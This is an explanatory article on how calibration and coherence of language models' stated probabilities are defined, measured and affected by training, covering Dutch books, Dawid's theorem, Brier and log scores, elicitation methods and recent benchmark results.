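# Calibration and coherence of probabilities stated by language models

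## What calibrated and coherent mean

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and coherent if its judgements could all come from one probability distribution. For example, its chance of rain and its chance of no rain must add up to 100%. Statisticians developed both ideas for human forecasters and bettors, and researchers now apply them to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will answer almost any question of the form "how likely is it that...?" with a number. A model's *stated probability* is the number it gives, in words or through its output tokens (word fragments), for how likely something is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, note that people increasingly use such numbers to make decisions and may trust that the numbers reflect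 a coherent picture of the world.

### Three linked questions

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. In *Calibration of probabilities*, a survey of research up to 1980, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) describe the subjectivist view that a probability is a degree of belief in a proposition. Take three propositions about tomorrow: it rains, the train runs late, and a commuter named Ana misses her morning meeting. Rain delays trains and late trains delay Ana, so an opinion about one proposition is relevant to the others.

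A *world* is one complete, logically possible assignment of true or false to all the propositions. Three propositions give eight worlds here. A *joint distribution* assigns each world a probability, with a total of 1. Suppose it looks like this:

| Rain | Train late | Meeting missed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.15 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.15 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.02 |
| yes | no | no | 0.18 |
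| no | yes | yes | 0.05 |
| no | yes | no | 0.05 |
| no | no | yes | 0.04 |
| no | no | no | 0.36 |

The other probabilities can be computed from this table by adding and dividing. The *marginal probability* of a proposition is the total probability of the worlds where it is true: 0.50 for rain, 0.40 for a late train, and 0.26 for a missed meeting. A *conditional probability* is computed using only the worlds where the condition is true. The worlds where the train is late have a total probability of 0.40, and those where Ana also misses her meeting have a total of 0.20, so the probability of a missed meeting given a late train is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. Given a punctual train, it is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

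The *law of total probability* puts these pieces back together:

P(missed) = P(late) × P(missed | late) + P(on time) × P(missed | on time) = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26

*Bayes' rule* turns a conditional probability around. Ana hears that the train is late and wonders whether it is raining. Trains are late on 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so

P(rain | late) = P(late | rain) × P(rain) / P(late) = 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.75

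The same step is simpler in odds, the ratio p / (1 − p). Rain starts at odds of 1 to 1. A late train is three times as likely in rain as in dry weather, so the odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75 again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the *log-odds* of rain go from 0 to about 1.10. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures disagreements between a model's answers in log-odds, where a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

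### Coherence

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define a list of stated probabilities as coherent if some probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to the events. The distribution need not be the true one, so two people can state very different probabilities for the same events and both be coherent.

Any three numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent answers to the three plain questions about Ana's morning, because one can always build a table that yields them. Incoherence becomes possible once the list includes a question whose answer the others constrain. A model that gives rain 0.50 and "rain and a late train" 0.60 is incoherent, because every world with rain and a late train is also a world with rain. Sometimes the constraint is harder to spot. For example, a model might give rain 0.90, a late train 0.80, and both together 0.50.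 Any two of these answers are coherent, but all three together imply an impossible probability of 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 1.20 for "rain or a late train", which the model was not asked about.

Conditional probabilities add constraints. If a model gives the same probabilities as the right-hand side of the total-probability equation above but puts the missed meeting at 0.40, its direct answer differs from the value those probabilities imply by 0.14, or about 0.64 in log-odds.

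Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat such identities as axioms for testing a model, much as psychologists tested people. In an early result they describe, GPT-4's answers for an event and its negation, and for "and" and "or" combinations, departed from the identities systematically and in ways that resembled human errors. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

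### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, describe the standard way to measure it, which is to collect many assessments of questions with known answers, group those with similar probabilities (such as 0.60 to 0.69), and compute the proportion of true propositions in each group. Plotting that proportion against the average stated probability gives the calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

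Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) observes that the same is true of logical statements, where answering every time with the fraction of the pool that is true also gives calibrated probabilities. Scoring rules, which grade each forecast against its outcome, penalise such uninformative answers.

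### Why neither implies the other

Coherent but badly calibrated answers are easy to produce. If a model puts probability 1 on the single world where it stays dry, the train is punctual and Ana makes her meeting, all its answers are 0 or 1 and every identity holds. If it then rains, the train is late and Ana misses the meeting, all three answers are as wrong as they could be, but they still pass a coherence check. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, therefore interprets passing a coherence check as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

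A model can be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a model is asked whether each candidate will win in 100 elections with three candidates each. That makes 300 questions, and the answer to 100 of them is yes. The model is also asked 300 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 200 of those is yes. If it gives yes a probability of 0.5 on all 600 questions, it is calibrated, because the answer to exactly half of them is yes. But its probabilities for each election sum to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't sum to more than 1.

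A reader may object to the pooling, since the elections taken separately show a stated probability of 0.5 against a frequency of one third. Kato proves that this objection is partly right. If the answers to each question in a related set are calibrated on their own, then the *averages* of those answers over many inputs are coherent, but the individual answers need not be. In Kato's counterexample, an event happens half the time. Asked about the event, the model says 0 or 1 and is always correct; asked about its negation, it always says 0.5. The answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, but on every input the two answers sum to either 0.5 or 1.5 rather than 1.

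Calibration on each question separately does not guarantee coherence, but joint calibration does. Joint calibration groups inputs by the model's whole set of answers and requires every stated probability to match the frequency within that group. Frequencies within a single group obey the rules of probability, so the stated probabilities must too. For example, a model that gives 1 for an event and 0.5 for its negation fails this test, because the negation cannot be true half the time if the event always happens. Joint calibration is much harder to measure, since the same combination of answers has to recur many times.

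The difference between calibration and coherence matters for commercial products. Kato discusses Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities for named options instead of text and whose documentation describes it as calibrated. In an earlier audit that Kato cites, Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, each queried separately, summed to 1.14 on average. The documentation for the version Kato examined also advised users not to expect answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities. The calibration claim and this advice need not conflict.

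### Dawid's theorem

A classical result in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to connect calibration and coherence. It concerns a coherent Bayesian forecaster who has a single joint distribution, Π, over everything he might ever observe, and who makes each day's forecast by conditioning Π on all that has happened so far. The result depends on feedback, meaning that he knows whether it rained today before he forecasts tomorrow's rain.

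A set of test days can be chosen by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as taking all days on which his forecast was close to 30%. Dawid proved that, with probability one under Π, the difference between the proportion of test days on which it rained and the average forecast for those days goes to zero as the number of test days grows without limit. The same holds for days with forecasts near 40%, and so on for other values, so the forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run.

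Each forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) given the past. He therefore expects the error, outcome minus forecast, to average zero whatever came before. Dawid divides each day's error by the number of test days so far and adds up the results. This running sum is a martingale, a process whose next step always has expectation zero, and its variance stays below about 0.41 however long it runs. A martingale with bounded variance converges, so the average error tends to zero.

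But the certainty is the forecaster's own. Suppose 80% of temperatures, over many days, exceed the values he had judged to be even bets. Under Π this has almost no chance of happening, so a coherent forecaster must keep dismissing the idea that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. If he starts correcting his numbers, he gives up coherence. Dawid found this hard to accept, and suggested that a forecaster should treat his own distribution as tentatively as any statistical system, and modify or replace it when it fails. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less troubled because, in his view, coherence requires very little. A person who is sure of rain on all odd-numbered days and of none on even-numbered days is coherent, even though an event to which he gave probability zero will probably happen soon.

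Dawid had left open whether some distribution might be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can be, using an example in which the actual chance of rain depends on the forecast so that the two never agree. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) gives a simpler example, in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Forecasts below one half are then always too low, and all others are too high. Belot also proves that, for any forecasting system, the set of sequences on which it is calibrated is topologically negligible.

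This result gives little reason to worry about actual weather forecasters. "Negligible" is meant in the topological sense, the weather does not react to forecasts, and Dawid cites evidence that experienced forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. He also gives a condition under which coherence does lead to actual calibration. Roughly, the forecaster's model must include the process that generates the data, rule out no version of that process in advance, and allow the forecaster to learn from the data which version is true. Checking the forecasts against each other cannot verify this condition, because it concerns the world. A language model that answers each question in a fresh session also does not get the feedback that Dawid's theorem assumes.

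### Why the two tests go together

Measuring calibration requires resolved outcomes. Kato points out that in deployment these may be expensive to obtain, arrive weeks late or never arrive. Testing coherence requires only the model's answers and the logical relations among the questions, so it can be done for next year's events or for questions whose truth nobody knows. Andrews and Sarkar test coherence by treating stated probabilities as betting prices and searching for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever the true answers are.

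Incoherence also gives some information about error. If a direct answer disagrees with the law of total probability applied to the model's other answers, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. Potash tested seven models on questions whose answers can be computed exactly. Within each model, larger disagreements tended to occur with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 (1 would mean identical rankings). Part of this correlation is expected because any disagreement implies an error, but it makes the check useful when the correct answers are unknown.

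Incoherence sometimes implies a minimum level of miscalibration. In one of Kato's examples, a model answers a question and its negation with probabilities (0, 1/2), (1, 1/2), (0, 3/4) or (1, 1/4), equally often. Suppose the answers to the question itself are perfect. Then the negation is always true when the model gives it 3/4 and never true when it gives it 1/4. Those answers are off by 1/4 on half the inputs, so the average calibration error over both questions is 1/16. Kato proves that the error is at least 1/16 whatever the true answers are.

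Correcting a model's calibration can make coherent probabilities incoherent. If only 40% of the propositions that a model puts at 0.5 are true, the obvious correction is to read every 0.5 as 0.4. But if the model puts both rain and no rain at 0.5, both become 0.4, and they no longer add up to 1. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that, given coherent probabilities over a fine enough set of events, any correction that depends only on the stated number makes them incoherent unless it leaves every probability unchanged.

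Coherence becomes harder to test as the number of propositions grows. Three propositions have at most eight possible worlds, which can all be listed, but thirty can have more than a billion. Testers can instead check a few related answers at a time, but passing these small checks may mean little. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four specialist components one question each about which sector would produce the largest American AI startup IPO of 2026. Each answer was reasonable on its own. The four sectors covered all the possibilities without overlap, so the probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 2.50. Checking the four answers together reveals the error, but with hundreds of linked questions it may be impossible to check all the answers together. Can checks on small groups of answers ever establish that the whole set is coherent?

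## Eliciting a model's probabilities and testing their calibration

Testers can get a probability from a model by asking it to state one, reading the probability it assigns to a "yes" token, counting how often it gives each answer over repeated runs, or training a small statistical model on the network's internal activity. These methods often give different numbers for the same question, partly because the numbers are probabilities of different things.

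### Getting a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, and this works with any model. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that letter was to be right. Much calibration research asks for the probability that the model's own answer is correct, which is called *confidence*. Forecasting questions ask for the probability of an outside event instead. In both cases the model produces the number as text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt rather than uncertainty. Models also tend to round their numbers, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 91.4%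 of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

Token probabilities avoid this rounding. At every step a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose a tester asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56, "no" 0.14, and the remaining 0.30 to other openings, such as a remark that it is only a language model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose leaving out the evasions and computing

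credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80

A *credence* is a degree of belief. The full definition adds up the probabilities of every way of agreeing ("yeah", "indeed") and of every way of disagreeing; using only "yes" and "no" is an approximation. These are probabilities that certain words come next, so treating their ratio as the probability of, say, rain requires an argument. The method also works rather poorly for models that reason in writing, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, that sentence biases the probability of the token C, as Michael and colleagues point out.

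Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a tester can also ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If the model answers "rain" eight times, the estimated probability that it gives that answer is 80% at that level of randomness. This measures how stable the answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong, since a model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

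A *probe* is a simple regression on the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and fit the probe to predict which ones the model gets right. The probe's output estimates the model's success rate on similar questions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, note that the correctness labels add information from outside the model, so the probe's output is harder to interpret as the model's own belief.

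### Why the methods disagree

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared these methods on one small open model, Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 trivia questions. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Confidence stated in words scored 0.554. The model claimed near-certainty on 97.7% of the questions but got 57.2% right, so its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The spread of its probabilities for the first token scored 0.701, and a probe scored 0.805. Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but Cacioli computed its confidence by counting correct answers over ten runs. This requires the answer key, so it can't be used to decide whether to trust an unchecked answer.

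Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of the activations. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had each model try each question 50 times to measure its actual success rate. They fitted one probe to predict success and another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for its confidence. Both signals could be read from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

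Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly at right angles in every layer (the cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04). Miao and Ungar also showed that the confidence signal had a causal effect. By adding or subtracting a "confidence" vector, they moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 23% to 99%. Asking the model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply changed the two directions from weakly aligned (a cosine of up to 0.26) to opposed (as low as −0.63), as measured by contrasting high and low cases.

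Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. This seems plausible for small models, but the cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. It mainly shows that the probes rely on different features. The separation also can't be complete in every model, since Michael and colleagues found similar calibration errors for stated confidence and token probabilities on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated.

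### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives probabilities for 100 propositions and uses only three values:

| Stated probability | Propositions | True | Frequency | Stated minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

On the calibration curve, also called a *reliability diagram*, the point for 0.2 lies slightly above the diagonal and the other two lie below it. The usual one-number summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of propositions:

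ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean stated probability in bin b − frequency in bin b| = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10

Without the absolute value signs, the same sum gives 0.06, which is the average stated probability (0.56) minus the overall frequency (0.50). This signed version shows whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out.

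Real models state many different probabilities, so testers typically group them into equal intervals, or bins, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes. The choice of bins can change the result. If a tester used two bins split at 0.7, the 0.2s and 0.6s in the table would fall in the same bin. Their average stated probability is one third, and one third of them are true, so that bin looks perfectly calibrated and the ECE drops to 0.06, even though the model's answers are the same. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers of exactly 1, to single out claims of certainty.

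ECE also gives a perfect score to a model that states its overall success rate every time, which is the uninformative weather forecaster again. The *Brier score* avoids this by comparing each probability p with its outcome y (1 if true, 0 if false):

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The model in the table scores 0.212. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a decomposition from 1973 to separate what goes into this number. If f_b is the frequency in each group and f the overall frequency, then

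Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(p_b − f_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(f_b − f)² + f(1 − f) = 0.012 − 0.050 + 0.250

The 0.012 is the calibration term, often called *reliability*, although lower is better. The 0.050 is *resolution*, which rewards the model for sorting propositions into groups with different frequencies. The 0.250 is *uncertainty*, which depends only on how evenly the outcomes split, not on the model. Perfect recalibration would improve the score by just 0.012.

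Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare because of the uncertainty term. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), which forecasts the spread of new words, reports a Brier score that rose from 0.067 to 0.115 between two experiments while the calibration term stayed below 0.001. The experiments had different base rates, and the forecasts in the second were less informative but still well calibrated. The paper also notes that the three terms may not add up to the original score when testers bin continuous probabilities.

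The *log score* is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). It is 0.63 for the table, against 0.69 for always answering 0.5. It differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. The log penalty for giving a false proposition a probability of 0.99 is 4.6, rising to 6.9 for 0.999 and infinity for 1, whereas the Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1.

### Proper scoring rules

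A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it actually holds. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster's real probability is q and it reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = q. The log score is also proper. The absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. When q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but reporting 1 reduces it to 0.30.

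A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting its honest probabilities, but a model answering a test question has no obvious stake in its score. Yamin and colleagues observe that it is difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. In evaluation, a proper rule ensures that a tester doesn't rank exaggerated probabilities above honest ones. When developers use the score as a training reward, it gives the model an actual incentive.

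### Recent results on question answering

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and on judging whether given answers were hallucinated, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

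The effect of difficulty is hard to isolate because hard questions usually differ from easy ones in other ways too. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to address this. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability is the sum of the chances of dying at each age in that window, calculated from American life tables. For the one-year window, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year window, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

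On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models. Their ECE averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, although their guesses were only slightly better. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst. Its confidence hardly changed as the task became harder, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

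Part of the hard-easy effect may be a statistical artefact. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones, even without a general bias toward overconfidence. The numbers also warrant caution. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, and Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in more than reasoning, so differences in their results may not be due to reasoning alone.

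ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers 15 models, most of them newer. It has 200 private questions in four categories: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered each question three times. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, but five models scored worse than random guessing would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, came last with 0.367.

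The benchmark also allows a cleaner comparison of reasoning effort, because GPT-5 ran at three settings. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Going from low to standard effort seems to help, but there is no sign that going from standard to high does.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question and scored 0.105. The near-tie is misleading. The outcome here is whether the answerer's *own* answer is right, so a more accurate answerer gets a lower uncertainty term for free. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Relative to those baselines, the volunteer gained far more from knowing which answers to doubt. With one person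 and 200 questions, though, this says little about people in general.

### Forecasts and recalibration

Forecasting questions avoid this complication because every forecaster predicts the same outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares language models with a calibrated external forecast on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the external forecast's 0.076. Combining the two brought the score to 0.073, a 3.35% improvement on the external forecast, so the models contributed some information.

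If a model's errors are systematic, a developer can correct them afterwards. *Platt scaling* fits a straight line in log-odds to past forecasts and outcomes:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a forecast of 0.95 becomes about 0.89. The same a and b apply to every question, so if a model is overconfident about elections but rightly near-certain about some type of economic statistic, correcting the election forecasts makes the economic ones worse. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, uses *hierarchical* Platt scaling, which adds a separate offset to b for each source of questions. A penalty keeps the offsets small unless the data support larger ones.

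Murphy tested hierarchical Platt scaling on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that mixes prediction-market questions with questions about whether some statistic will rise. The gain was largest for a model that answered in a single step, without searching the web, and had the market price or a typical base rate in its prompt. On the statistical questions, its Brier score was about 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Ordinary Platt scaling barely changed this score, while the hierarchical version lowered it to about 0.186.

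Murphy's full system searches the web step by step and averages five runs. The paper's abstract reports a significant gain from hierarchical calibration, but in the paper's own comparison the effect on the full system was too small to distinguish from zero, and ordinary Platt scaling did equally well overall. The system's better evidence seems to have left little miscalibration to correct. Platt scaling also depends only on the stated number and the source, so Kadane and Fischhoff's warning that recalibration can make coherent forecasts incoherent applies to it.

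### How training creates and damages calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and they grade its predictions with the log score. Suppose a passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time. Because the log score is proper, the model minimises its expected penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities toward calibration about which text comes next. This calibration extends to facts only as far as the text reflects them, for example where exam questions usually appear with the right answers.

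Early results fitted this account. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence if prompted appropriately. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report plotted calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the later stages of training. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and the finished model's matched it noticeably less well.

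Later training can damage calibration in at least two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters like confident replies, the model will learn to sound confident. Models are also trained on maths or coding problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this reward doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves.

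An obvious remedy is to put a proper scoring rule into the reward. One such method, RLCR, pays

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the best it can do is to state c = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model still benefits from being right more often.

In practice this works only partly because the model learns only from confidence values it produces during training, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to the probability of producing it, so a value the model almost never produces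 gets almost no reinforcement. With RLCR, Qwen3-8B reduced its calibration error by shifting between a few high values, but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Their solution is to teach the model a wider range of values first. They sample 50 responses to each question and assign each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own correctness. If 40 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, which still average to 0.8. The model trains on an equal number of responses for each target value before reinforcement learning starts. The resulting calibration errors for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight maths and eight general benchmarks, were:

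| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Wider range first, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse only on the general questions, which were unlike the training problems. Even the best method was off by 18 percentage points on those questions, so a model calibrated on one kind of question may still be badly calibrated on another.

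Cacioli's original plan was to train Gemma only on questions it usually got right, but this left almost no examples of low confidence, and the method failed. Including the other questions raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, meaning that it better separated right answers from wrong ones. The confidence was still not calibrated. It was now either 5% or 95%, and the answers given 95% were right only 77% of the time.

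### Is a stated number a belief?

A model can be well calibrated whether or not it believes the probabilities it states, just as a thermometer can be well calibrated without believing anything. Belief matters more for coherence, because if the probabilities don't reflect an underlying opinion, it's not clear why they should be consistent with one another.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally and are making claims that could be true or false. Keeling and Street consider it at least plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have them, they think the published measurements may generally be wrong, because the experimental techniques may not reliably reveal what those credences are. The disagreements between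 verbal, token-based and probe-based estimates give some support to this concern.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether pretrained models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of a pretrained model is defective only if it predicts text badly, and a false representation can sometimes predict text very well. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue that these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. There is also no reason to demand coherence from a model whose task is to imitate text that contradicts itself. Training for truthfulness changes this, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they *think* is true, so the connection to truth may not be close enough.

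If this is right, a model without beliefs can have better-calibrated probabilities than a model with them. On this view, the pretrained GPT-4 probably had no beliefs for its probabilities to measure, and the later training that might have given it beliefs also made its calibration worse.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions, without trying to determine what the model believes. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients from four medical datasets. The model stated the probability that the patient had a condition in one session, and in a separate session it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

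Their main test checks whether the true outcome helps predict a decision once the stated probability is known. If the decision-maker is rational and reports honestly, the outcome should not help, whatever their preferences and even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a doctor gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of having a condition, but diagnoses it more often in the group that turns out to have it. The doctor must be using information that the 30% leaves out.

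All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed. Knowing the outcome improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some cases and by 23% in the worst. Some of this improvement might reflect preferences about particular kinds of patient rather than hidden information. After Yamin and colleagues allowed for the patient details, knowing the outcome still improved predictions significantly in 12 of the 16 cases, though usually by less. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change the result.

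The models did better on a weaker requirement, that a higher stated probability should make a positive diagnosis more likely relative to a negative one. Only Llama 4 on the diabetes data violated it significantly. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the numbers are often a useful, if imperfect, guide to how a model decides. An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass their main test, so passing the tests would not prove that a number is a belief. The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. The models whose numbers best fitted their decisions did not consistently do better on that check.

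## Measuring incoherence with a Dutch book

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a claim and its negation, and will bet at those prices. A bookmaker sells the forecaster a bet on each, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. The forecaster pays $1.02 and exactly one bet wins, so the bookmaker keeps two cents whether or not the claim is true. This is one of the simplest Dutch books, and the size of the guaranteed profit can serve as a measure of incoherence.

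A list of stated probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to the events. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem for a finite list of events: the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. So if a proper search finds no Dutch book, no other test of the same answers can show that they break the rules of probability.

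### Events, worlds and the marginal polytope

A bet with stake b on an event costs b times the event's stated probability and pays b if the event happens. If the stake is negative, the bettor sells the bet, receiving the price and paying out if the event happens.

Three events are possible on Ana's morning: it rains, the train is late, and both happen. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether it rains and whether the train is late. A matrix of zeros and ones records which events hold in each world.

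| Event | Rain, late | Rain, on time | Dry, late | Dry, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column lists the answers of a forecaster who is certain of that world. A less certain forecaster averages the columns, weighting each by the probability of its world. For example, probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40 for the four worlds give 0.50 for rain, 0.40 for a late train and 0.30 for both. The set of all such weighted averages is the *marginal polytope*, and a list of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is in this set.

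Here the polytope is a tetrahedron in three-dimensional space, with the four columns as its corners. Hess and Levine work out the faces for an equivalent example about warm and rainy weather. Each face corresponds to an inequality:

- P(both) ≥ 0
- P(both) ≤ P(rain)
- P(both) ≤ P(late)
- P(rain) + P(late) − P(both) ≤ 1

Hess and Levine also show how to read each inequality as a bet. The earlier incoherent answers (0.90 for rain, 0.80 for a late train, 0.50 for both) violate the last inequality, so a bettor can sell one unit each of "rain" and "late" and buy one unit of "both", collecting 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 1.20 up front. If it rains or the train is late, the bettor pays out a net 1 (if both happen, the bettor pays out 2 and gets 1 back). If neither happens, the bettor pays nothing. The profit is at least 0.20 whatever happens.

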